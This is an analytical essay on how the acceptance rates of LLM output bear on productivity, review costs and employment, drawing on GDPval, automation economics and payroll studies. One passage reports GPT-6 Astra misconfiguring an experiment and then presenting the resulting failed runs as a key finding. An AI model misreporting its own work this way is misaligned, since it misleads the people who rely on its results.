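AI work has improved quickly on the harder tests too. The best RLI score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, partly because the models were better. The Center for AI Safety also gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two new models, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The published results don't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the 15.8% score may already be out of date.

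In Epoch's testing, Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 had about a month earlier, assuming the tasks and grading were comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had, but it came first on GDPx, a test of 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Apparently no single model is best for work in general.

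Kan and colleagues also think it is a mistake to choose test tasks from O\*NET, as the MIT study did, or by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks already can't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. This is a good argument for testing the newest models on difficult, valuable work, but a less convincing criticism of the MIT study, whose aim was to learn how LLMs do on a broad range of ordinary tasks. For those tasks, a cheaper model may be all an employer needs.

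The mistakes AI makes are also changing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 close to the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but writes that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts.

Epoch's examples illustrate these gaps. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information into the chart that its point was lost. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer would have to know how the experiment should have been set up to catch this mistake, whereas simple arithmetic is enough to catch the one in the restaurant bill.

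## When an acceptable output replaces a worker's effort

Mertens and colleagues treat a score of 7 or higher as a sign that AI could take over a task. But that score came from a rater who had already read the answer. Someone who uses an LLM at work gets the answer without the score, so they must either check it or use it unchecked. How much effort the AI replaces depends on which they do, and on how much work the checks, repairs and missed errors create.

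A simple model shows how these costs combine for one task at a time. It ignores the price of the LLM, which for a single text answer is usually tiny compared with a worker's wages.

### Checking every answer

Suppose a worker checks every answer and repairs the bad ones. Let *c* be the time it takes to check an answer, *r* the time it takes to repair a bad one, and *p* the acceptance rate. The worker always spends *c*, and spends *r* on the share of answers that fail, so the expected human time per task is:

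*c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

One example is a task that would take a person 2.75 hours and for which the July ratings give an acceptance rate of 60%. If checking takes half an hour and a repair takes an hour and a half (the study measured neither), the expected time is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.1 hours, a saving of 1.65 hours.

| Change to the example | Human time per task |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.1 hours |
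| The acceptance rate is 90% | 0.65 hours |
| The worker redoes bad answers from scratch | 1.6 hours |
| Checking takes 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Checking takes 1.5 hours and the worker redoes bad answers from scratch | 2.6 hours |

At an acceptance rate of 90%, the worker spends more than three-quarters of the remaining time checking. Even with a perfect LLM, they would still spend half an hour checking unless they had good reason to believe it was perfect. Under this arrangement, an answer that scores 9 saves the worker from drafting but not from checking.

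The formula also assumes that the worker notices every bad answer, which is optimistic. If they notice only 80% of them, and each one they miss leads to 20 lost hours, the total rises from 1.1 to about 2.6 hours, barely less than doing the task by hand.

Reviewers who trust the AI too much are faster but miss more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes an experiment in which over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let through enough extra errors to lose 135 minutes later. The reviewer was itself an LLM, and its instructions specified how much time checking and errors would take, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how people behave.

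David Autor, an MIT economist, describes in LaMontagne's *AI and Productivity* an AI system for reading chest X-rays that did as well as two-thirds of radiologists on its own. But radiologists who used it as an aid got worse. When they disagreed with the system, they tended to defer to it, even when they had been right.

### Skipping the check

If nobody checks the answers, the AI saves all of the human time, *H*, but each bad answer causes some extra loss. Using the AI pays only if the expected loss is smaller than the time saved. The loss from one bad answer, measured in hours of work, therefore has to be below:

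*H* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In the example, the limit is 2.75 ÷ 0.4, or about 6.9 hours. If a bad status report wastes more than 6.9 hours of other people's time, the project manager should not send reports without reading them. At an acceptance rate of 90%, the limit is 27.5 hours, because only a quarter as many reports are bad.

Reliability matters much more when no one checks the work. Raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 90% saves a worker who checks every output only 27 minutes per task. Without checking, the same increase means an unacceptable output can cause four times as large a loss before using the AI stops being worthwhile.

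Human work contains errors too, so only the *extra* loss from using AI should count. If a person would get the task wrong 10% of the time, with the same consequences, the limit in the example rises from 6.9 hours to 2.75 ÷ (0.4 − 0.1), or about 9.2 hours. If people failed as often as the AI, there would be no limit. The MIT study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show how large this adjustment should be.

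Even when unchecked AI use saves time over doing the task by hand, checking the output might save more. With the assumed times and a reviewer who catches every bad answer, skipping the check saves the most time only if a bad answer wastes less than 1.5 + 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 2.75 hours. Between 2.75 and 6.9 hours, unchecked AI use is better than doing the task by hand but worse than checking. Above 6.9 hours, it is worse than doing the task by hand.

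An employer could also check answers until enough of them pass in a row, then stop. *Counting the Bandages* calculates the required streak by dividing 3 by the highest error rate at which skipping review would be acceptable. A streak that long is enough because an AI with exactly that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of producing one.

Suppose a bad answer wastes ten hours. Skipping the check makes sense if the error rate is below 0.5 ÷ (10 − 1.5), or about 5.9%, so the employer should first see about 51 good answers in a row. Checking them takes about 25 hours, which is worthwhile for a weekly report but not for a task the company does twice a year.

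This kind of audit would also help answer Thompson's question of whether AI is reliable at some tasks or erratic at all of them. An LLM with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would produce ten good answers in a row only 0.6% of the time. A short run of checks can therefore show that the success rate on a task is well above the average, though ruling out rare errors takes many more.

### When a bare pass is enough

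An answer that only just passes is good enough if nobody would reward better work and either the answer is easy to check or errors would do so little harm that the worker can skip the check.

A restaurant bill meets all of these conditions. No guest pays extra for a well-written bill, the calamari mistake costs $6.48 and requires an apology, and a server can check the sums quickly. An error in the tutor's bibliography entry could be more serious, but the entry is still easy to check because looking up a DOI takes seconds.

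*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, similarly distinguishes tasks by how much faster they are to check than to do. Copying specific details out of documents takes much longer than checking them, so a tool can save time even if someone reviews everything. In work that relies heavily on judgment, a reviewer may have to think through the whole decision again, in which case the tool saves no time. Sorting tasks this way is more useful than sorting them by length, which barely predicts whether an answer will be good.

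It also recommends two easy tests before a firm adopts a tool: running the same input three times and checking whether the passages the AI cites exist. A firm should also ask the vendor whether the system can detect its own errors. If an LLM could reliably flag its doubtful answers, a worker would need to check only those.

A bare pass isn't enough when errors are both expensive and hard to find, as in GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch AI.

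A minimally sufficient answer also isn't enough when work competes with other people's. A grant proposal that meets every requirement can still lose to a better one. For a 2.75-hour task, about 50% of the answers in the July version were of at least average quality, and 27% were superior. If the worker accepted only superior answers and spent the same hour and a half improving each of the others, the expected time would rise from 1.1 to 1.6 hours.

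That is still a decent saving, but the assumed repair time is probably too low. Turning a competent proposal into an excellent one may require a better idea, and the worker might have to start again. In that case, the expected time would be 2.5 hours, and the AI would save only about 15 minutes.

### GDPval's time and cost estimates

GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, provides measured times for a similar calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task would take if an expert tried an AI once, reviewed the result, and did the whole task themselves if it wasn't good enough. Their formula adds the AI's time to the formula for checked work above and replaces the repair time with the time for a full redo.

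Experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average. A review took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. If an expert reviewed every output and did the task themselves in the other 61% of cases, the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

| Model | Win rate | Speed without review or redoing | Speed with one try, then redoing failures | Speed with repeated tries |
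|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

*Speeds are relative to an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means that the AI slowed the expert down.*

The gap between 90 times and 1.12 times as fast is a good reason to distrust AI productivity claims that leave out review. An AI had to win on about 28% of tasks to make up for the time spent on reviews, and GPT-4o was well short of that.

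The estimates for repeated tries assume that each attempt has the same chance of success. If an AI always fails at certain tasks, trying again only adds reviews. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve the instructions after a failure and would get faster at reviewing.

Several of the other assumptions make AI look worse than it was. Few experts would throw away a report because of one wrong figure. The reviewers were also new to the task, while a worker who had set it would already know the background. And the estimates leave out the time it takes to review a person's work and the chance that this work is also unsatisfactory.

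The most important assumption here is that any answer worse than the expert's has to be redone. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to judge how serious GPT-5's failures were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a lower quality bar would save. If 61% of GPT-5's answers lost to the expert's and 29% of those were unusable, about 18% of all its answers were unusable. Redoing only those would cut the expected time to about 185 minutes, 2.2 times as fast as an expert working alone. That would save 54% of the expert's time, compared with 11% if the work had to match an expert's.

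The estimates also leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, or roughly one in 55 of all its answers. If nobody checked the work, one catastrophe would cancel out the time saved on all 55 tasks if its harm were equivalent to losing more than about 370 hours, and the harm from a wrong diagnosis could easily exceed that.

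GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, compared with $86 for the review and $361 for an expert to do the work. With one try, the expected cost was 1.18 times lower than without AI. Almost all of the cost of using AI for this type of work was therefore people's time. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so output from newer models would probably need fewer repairs, but that alone wouldn't shorten the reviews.

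### Time spent on prompting and oversight

The two formulas leave out the time it takes to ask for the work. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this time in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, using 24 simple tasks that people could do in under five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medalists. They randomly assigned some participants to use an AI chatbot and others to work alone, and asked a separate group to predict how long each would take.

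People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the 37.6 seconds they spent dealing with the answer, even though participants copied and pasted 41% of the prompts from the instructions.

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI saved about 26 seconds on slightly harder tasks and no time on easy ones. This fits the restaurant example, where a server who has to type in every price may be better off with a calculator, however good the LLM's answer is. The study by Yu and colleagues provides little evidence about a task of 2.75 hours, where a minute of typing hardly matters, though collecting the facts could take much longer.

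After using AI on two tasks, people chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They also overestimated the time it saved by more than the other group did. Workers' own estimates of their time savings are therefore somewhat suspect.

Longer work can produce the same illusion. In a METR study of professional software developers, AI slowed participants down by 19%, according to Yu and colleagues. The participants thought it had made them about 20% more productive, Thompson said in a podcast that LaMontagne reports on. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the finding that participants misjudged AI's effect on their speed is probably more lasting.

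Thompson also cited research by the economist Anders Humlum for the claim that people spend roughly half of their time using LLMs on managing the AI, for example by refining prompts and checking quality. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a narrower finding about new tasks that arose because of AI chatbots, based on a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. Of the new tasks that were AI-related, 35% were quality review, ethics and compliance, and about 26% were integrating AI into the workplace.

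These are shares of new tasks, not of working time, so they don't support the claim "half of the time". New tasks weren't very common. In workplaces that did nothing to promote AI, about 8% of chatbot users reported them, compared with about 17% in workplaces that promoted it. The survey is better evidence that checking is a recognized part of working with AI than of how long it takes.

AI can save one person time while leaving someone else with more to check. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. In Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), Thompson described a similar problem among programmers, where writing code gets faster but reviewing it can get harder for someone else. He said the gains and the added work had so far been roughly equal, and he expected the balance to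 improve as companies adjust.

### Last-mile costs

Before an LLM can take over a routine task, someone usually has to connect it to the company's records, test it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Economists at FutureTech call the expense of adapting a general AI system to a particular use a "last-mile" cost. In MIT FutureTech's *Real reasons AI gains are slow* (2026), Thompson compares it to broadband, which is easy to bring within a mile of a house but very expensive to bring inside.

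One-off setup work has to be spread over every use. If the AI takes 400 hours of work to set up for the example task and then saves 1.65 hours each time, the company breaks even after about 240 tasks. That takes about five weeks at 50 tasks a week, but more than four and a half years at one a week, by which time the company may well have replaced the system.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much this matters for computer vision, AI that interprets images. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. Automating that task would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a custom vision system. Across the US economy, they found that the vision tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for such tasks.

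They counted only systems that could do the task as well as a human worker. One of their thresholds was the performance below which an employer would fire a person. That threshold applies to a worker's whole record, whereas the similar-sounding "minimally sufficient" rating, a 7 on the MIT scale, applies to a single answer. An employer might soon fire someone whose work was unusable without edits 40% of the time, even if the rest was excellent.

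Automation makes financial sense for much more work when companies share a system. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, Fleming, Li and Thompson estimate that if providers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, automation would be cheaper than human labor for tasks that account for up to 88% of vision-task pay. LLMs already work somewhat like this, because millions of customers use the same model. The 23% figure is therefore probably too low for text tasks, though each company still has to pay for its own integration and review.

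Companies can automate just part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modeled firms that choose how accurate an AI system to build. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but each further improvement costs more, so the cheapest choice is often to have the AI do part of the task and people finish it. They estimated that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of vision work, measured by pay, mostly through partial automation.

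Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last in many cases, even in the long run. Their reasoning is strongest where a firm has to pay for extra accuracy itself. A firm that rents an LLM gets a more accurate model whenever the developer releases one, and may pay little more for it. Text tasks could therefore move from partial to full automation faster than image tasks.

In the April version of the MIT study, Mertens and colleagues warn that their success rates do not mean that the same share of tasks can or should be automated today. Their sample leaned toward occupations that were easy to survey, and the facts supplied with each task may be costly or legally difficult to bring together in a real workplace. The study also did not consider whether using AI would be worth the expense, including last-mile costs.

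In the example, the true acceptance rate may be lower than 60%, and the formulas leave out the time needed to prepare each request and set up the system. AI would therefore probably replace less human effort than the acceptance rate implies.

### FutureTech's argument about cost

In their November 2026 Fortune essay, Damian Saccocio and Thompson shift the focus to cost. They argue that firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what it can do in a demonstration. They advise business leaders to judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction. They accept that LLMs are much cheaper to start using than custom vision systems, but say that moving from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

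This is good advice because, in the GDPval estimates, using GPT-5 cost less than 1% as much as reviewing its work. The MIT ratings give less support to their statement that AI is "a collaborator rather than a replacement" for most tasks. A success rate of about two-thirds makes review sensible when mistakes are serious, but the study didn't measure how serious mistakes were or how long it takes to find them. For tasks where mistakes are minor, the same success rate could be enough to replace the worker's effort entirely.

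Price may also matter more for the newest AI agents than it did for GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project, enough to pay a person for three hours at $50 an hour. For long jobs, the model above would need to include the cost of running the AI.

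## What task quality means for jobs

An LLM that writes a good status report does only one part of a project manager's job. The project manager also negotiates budgets, follows up with suppliers and calms down clients.

AI's effect on employment and pay depends on how the tasks in a job fit together, which the quality ratings don't measure. Economic theories of automation differ on how much a 60% acceptance rate should reassure workers.

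### When one weak part spoils the whole

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled production in the same way. Each of *n* workers does one task, and *q* is the share of the product's maximum value that survives a worker's performance on average. Leaving out capital, expected output is:

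*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *n* × *B*

*B* is the output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, a restaurant can't make up for a mediocre chef by hiring another mediocre one.

Suppose a job consists of five written outputs, all of which have to be acceptable. If each has a 60% chance of being acceptable, and the chances are independent, all five will be acceptable only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Raising the chance for each output to 90% raises the chance for all five to 59%, more than seven times as high. By this reasoning, the LLMs in the MIT study were a long way from replacing anyone responsible for a whole job.

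Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kremer assumed it for mistakes by different workers, but here a single LLM might write all five outputs, and its mistakes could share a cause, such as a poor grasp of the trade. If an LLM had an acceptance rate of 90% in half of all jobs and 30% in the other half, its average would still be 60%, but all five outputs would pass about 30% of the time, almost always in the jobs it is good at. If it kept the same average but got every job either entirely right or entirely wrong, all five would pass 60% of the time.

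Mistakes can also carry over from one output to the next, as when a wrong budget figure ends up in the report, the slides and the email to the client. This doesn't change the 8%, because the set already fails if the first output is wrong, but it does mean more outputs to repair.

The 8% also depends on treating every rejected output as worthless. Kremer's *q* measures how much of the value survives. The rejected answers in the July data scored 4.9 on average, close to "moderate edits". If a rejected answer kept 70% of its value, *q* would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and five such outputs together would keep 53% of their value. This seems closer to most office work, though one invented citation might still ruin a whole court filing.

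Finally, people can catch mistakes between steps. In one of Kremer's examples, Rembrandt's assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt adds the face and hands only if their work is acceptable. The most skilled workers do the last stages because a mistake there wastes more of the earlier work. That would suggest having an LLM write the early drafts and an experienced person write the final version.

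### Why a mediocre machine can still help

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses the same multiplication but adds that a worker's time is limited. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

Suppose a worker has two tasks and can reach a quality of 0.7 on each by spending half a day on it, or 0.9 on one by spending the whole day. Doing both gives an overall quality of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If an LLM does one task at a quality of 0.6, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and overall quality rises to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, even though the LLM does its task worse than the worker would have.

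If the LLM's quality rises to 0.9, the total rises to 0.81, and the worker's remaining task matters more because more value depends on it. Gans and Goldfarb therefore find that partial automation can raise workers' income. They also conclude that exposure indices, which add up a job's automatable tasks, overstate displacement when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. This is reassuring for the project manager, who has clients to deal with, but less so for someone whose tasks all consist of text an LLM could write.

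### Handing over several steps at once

An employer can also let an LLM do several steps in a row and have a person check only the final result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call this an AI chain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. For instance, a data scientist could have the AI fetch the data, run the analysis and write the report. Checking the report takes the same effort however many steps came before it, but each added step lowers the chance that the report is right.

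A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on quality. Suppose a job has five steps, and the AI tries again whenever a person finds a mistake:

| Success rate per step | Checks needed if a person checks every step | Checks needed if a person checks only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| 70% | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 1.7 |

*Average number of checks until all five steps are right, assuming that each attempt is independent and all checks take equal effort.*

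Checking work only at the end becomes the better choice once the success rate reaches about 67%. The best models in the MIT study passed that level in 2025 on tasks of about an hour and a half. The exact threshold doesn't mean much, since an LLM may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, but a small gain in quality near such a threshold could change how a firm organizes a job.

Demirer and colleagues similarly find that better AI may make little difference for a while and then cause an abrupt reorganization. So jobs may change abruptly even if AI improves as gradually as Mertens and colleagues argue. A chain of AI steps can also include one that a person would do better, because handing that step back to a person would mean an extra interruption.

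Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of chaining in how people already use AI. Steps done by AI are next to each other more often than chance would produce, and AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighboring steps. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers used a language model to infer it, but they found the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. These data on where people use AI fit the theory, but they include no ratings of its output, so they can't show what success rate made firms willing to use longer chains.

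### "So-so" automation

A 60% acceptance rate may protect workers less than the O-ring calculation suggests. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2019) model, from *Automation and New Tasks*, automation displaces people from the automated tasks but also raises productivity, which increases demand for labor in other tasks. Workers as a whole can lose out if the productivity effect is small.

Suppose a company pays $100 in wages for answering a batch of customer emails. One system could do it for $95 and another for $10. Either would displace $100 worth of work, but the first would save only $5, leaving very little money for lower prices or new hiring, while the second would save $90. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies with small gains like the first "so-so" and consider them a greater threat to employment and wages than "brilliant" ones.

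"So-so" describes the size of the productivity gain, not the quality of the output. An excellent robot is so-so if it costs almost as much as the worker it replaces, while a barely adequate LLM that costs almost nothing may not be. Quality still affects the gain because bad work also costs the company money. If the $10 system's replies were worth $85 less to the company than a person's, it would be no better than the $95 system.

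The LLMs in the MIT study could be on either side of this line. They are very cheap to run, and about half of their answers were at least as good as an average worker's, which suggests large savings. But 40% of the answers needed edits or a redo, and checking those answers or tolerating their flaws could use up much of the savings. The ratings can't settle the question because they measure only quality, not these costs and savings.

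A job isn't safe just because AI does it only modestly well. Acemoglu and Restrepo's example of a so-so technology is automated customer service, which displaced human representatives even though people generally considered it poor. Companies could keep using it because most of the inconvenience fell on customers. Workers are probably safer where bad output hurts the employer.

New tasks can make up for the loss of old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced US labor demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. They inferred both effects indirectly, from changes in labor's share of each industry's income. The MIT study can't show whether AI will create enough new work, because its tasks all come from a list of existing ones.

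### Expert and routine tasks

The effect on workers also depends on which part of the job the machine takes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two occupations in which computers took over much of the routine work:

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks: employment | 538,000 | 1.48 million |
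| Inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

*Pay is adjusted for inflation. Accounting clerks include bookkeepers and auditing clerks.*

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite effects on pay. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping, the easier part of their job, and kept the problem-solving. Fewer people were qualified for that work, so pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job when software began computing prices and checking records. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

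Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They rated how expert each task was from the words in its description, reasoning that descriptions of specialized tasks use rare words from a recognizable field. They then compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018. Occupations that lost easier tasks tended to have higher pay and lower employment, and the reverse was true of those that lost expert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, since occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may also have fallen because higher productivity met all the demand for their work.

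An acceptance rate doesn't show which of these paths an occupation will take. If an LLM did well at splitting complicated bills, which is one of the harder parts of a server's job, that job would become open to more people. If it did well at correcting bibliography entries, one of the easier parts of a tutor's job, tutoring would become more specialized. Mertens and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson on this point but don't report whether LLMs did better on the expert or the routine tasks within an occupation. Task length is a poor proxy for expertise, since some long tasks are merely tedious.

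Quality also affects whether a task still requires expertise. In Autor and Thompson's model, once a machine takes over a task, nobody needs the expertise for it anymore. But when an LLM's answers fail 40% of the time, someone still needs to know enough to recognize the failures. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch AI would have fooled a reviewer who didn't know how to run that kind of experiment. Where mistakes are that hard to spot, experts will probably keep their advantage until AI becomes much more reliable. If acceptance rates reach the 88% to 97% forecast for 2030, employers may start to trust less experienced people with the same work, which could push down experts' pay.

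In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson write that one technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations while opening up others. This makes any single prediction about AI's effect on wages doubtful.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings that Eloundou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4.

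They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment across the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

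The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay hardly changed, which doesn't fit very well with Autor and Thompson's theory, which predicts that pay and employment will move in opposite directions. But their theory describes changes over four decades, and base pay leaves out bonuses.

Several objections concern whether AI caused the gap:

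- **Interest rates.** Higher rates could have slowed hiring in the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued against this in February 2026, and in the August data the estimate barely changed when they allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.
- **Education.** In a statistical comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed ones. Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut this to 9 points, and adding interest rates and remote work left 8 points, which could be due to chance.
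- **Earlier trends.** Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.
- **The sample.** The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The sample has few small firms and too many workers in exposed occupations.

The education result is the most serious of these, but it is ambiguous. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the sort of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes a problem specific to graduates less likely, but they don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

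National data on graduates are mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government survey of households and found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The rate did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when it included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

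*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors had a 5-point drop in initial employment and a 13% drop in earnings, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This shift may explain some of the disagreement, since a finance graduate who takes a job in a shop doesn't count as unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also looked at graduates in general, so a problem concentrated in certain majors would be harder for them to detect.

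None of these results can be tied to the quality of AI output, because the exposure ratings don't measure it. A single occupation's acceptance rate in the MIT study is too unreliable to replace those ratings. The rates for broad job families are more reliable but could mislead. Repair and construction workers' text tasks had some of the highest acceptance rates, while computer and mathematical occupations reached only 55.6% in July. But text is a large part of a programmer's job and a small part of a repair worker's, so the programmer is probably more exposed despite the lower rate.

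The timing doesn't help much either. The gap widened while models were improving, but many other things changed over those years.

Imperfect AI could still plausibly affect beginners first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the checkable, procedural tasks that used to justify hiring them. A senior colleague usually reviews a beginner's work anyway, so even an LLM that works like Fortune's "disenchanted intern" may need little extra supervision. If so, a 60% acceptance rate leaves interns more exposed than experienced workers. The payroll data don't show what is happening to internships, because they include only full-time workers and don't separate interns from other young employees.

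### Delegated and collaborative use

The ADP study also compares occupations by whether people hand tasks over to AI (automation) or work on them with it (augmentation), based on the Anthropic Economic Index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations with a lot of automation. They measured how employment varied with each kind of use while holding the other and overall Claude use constant. When an occupation was one standard deviation higher in automation, a moderately large difference, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 points lower. Augmentation was most clearly linked to higher employment growth among older workers, by about 2 points for those aged 41 to 49. The result holds in both the March 2025 release of the Index and the pooled later ones. It is better evidence for AI's role than the overall gap, because neither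 interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

Delegation is also the closest thing in these data to a measure of quality. People presumably hand over a task more readily when past answers have been good enough. But they also delegate when a task is boring or mistakes don't matter, and they may misjudge how good the answers were. Without knowing what users did with the answers, nobody can tell whether AI does its best work in the occupations with the most delegation.

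### Call centers

Customer service is another field where people worry that AI will displace beginners, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note. The MIT result closest to call center work is for office and administrative support, the O\*NET family that includes customer service representatives, where raters accepted 63.9% of the answers in July. But those answers were single written replies with all the facts supplied, while a caller may be angry, leave out the account number or change the subject halfway through. Counting jobs wouldn't show how well chatbots do this work either, because a call center could shrink if chatbots solve many customers' problems or if the company tolerates more unsolved ones. Data on repeat calls and complaints would help distinguish the two.
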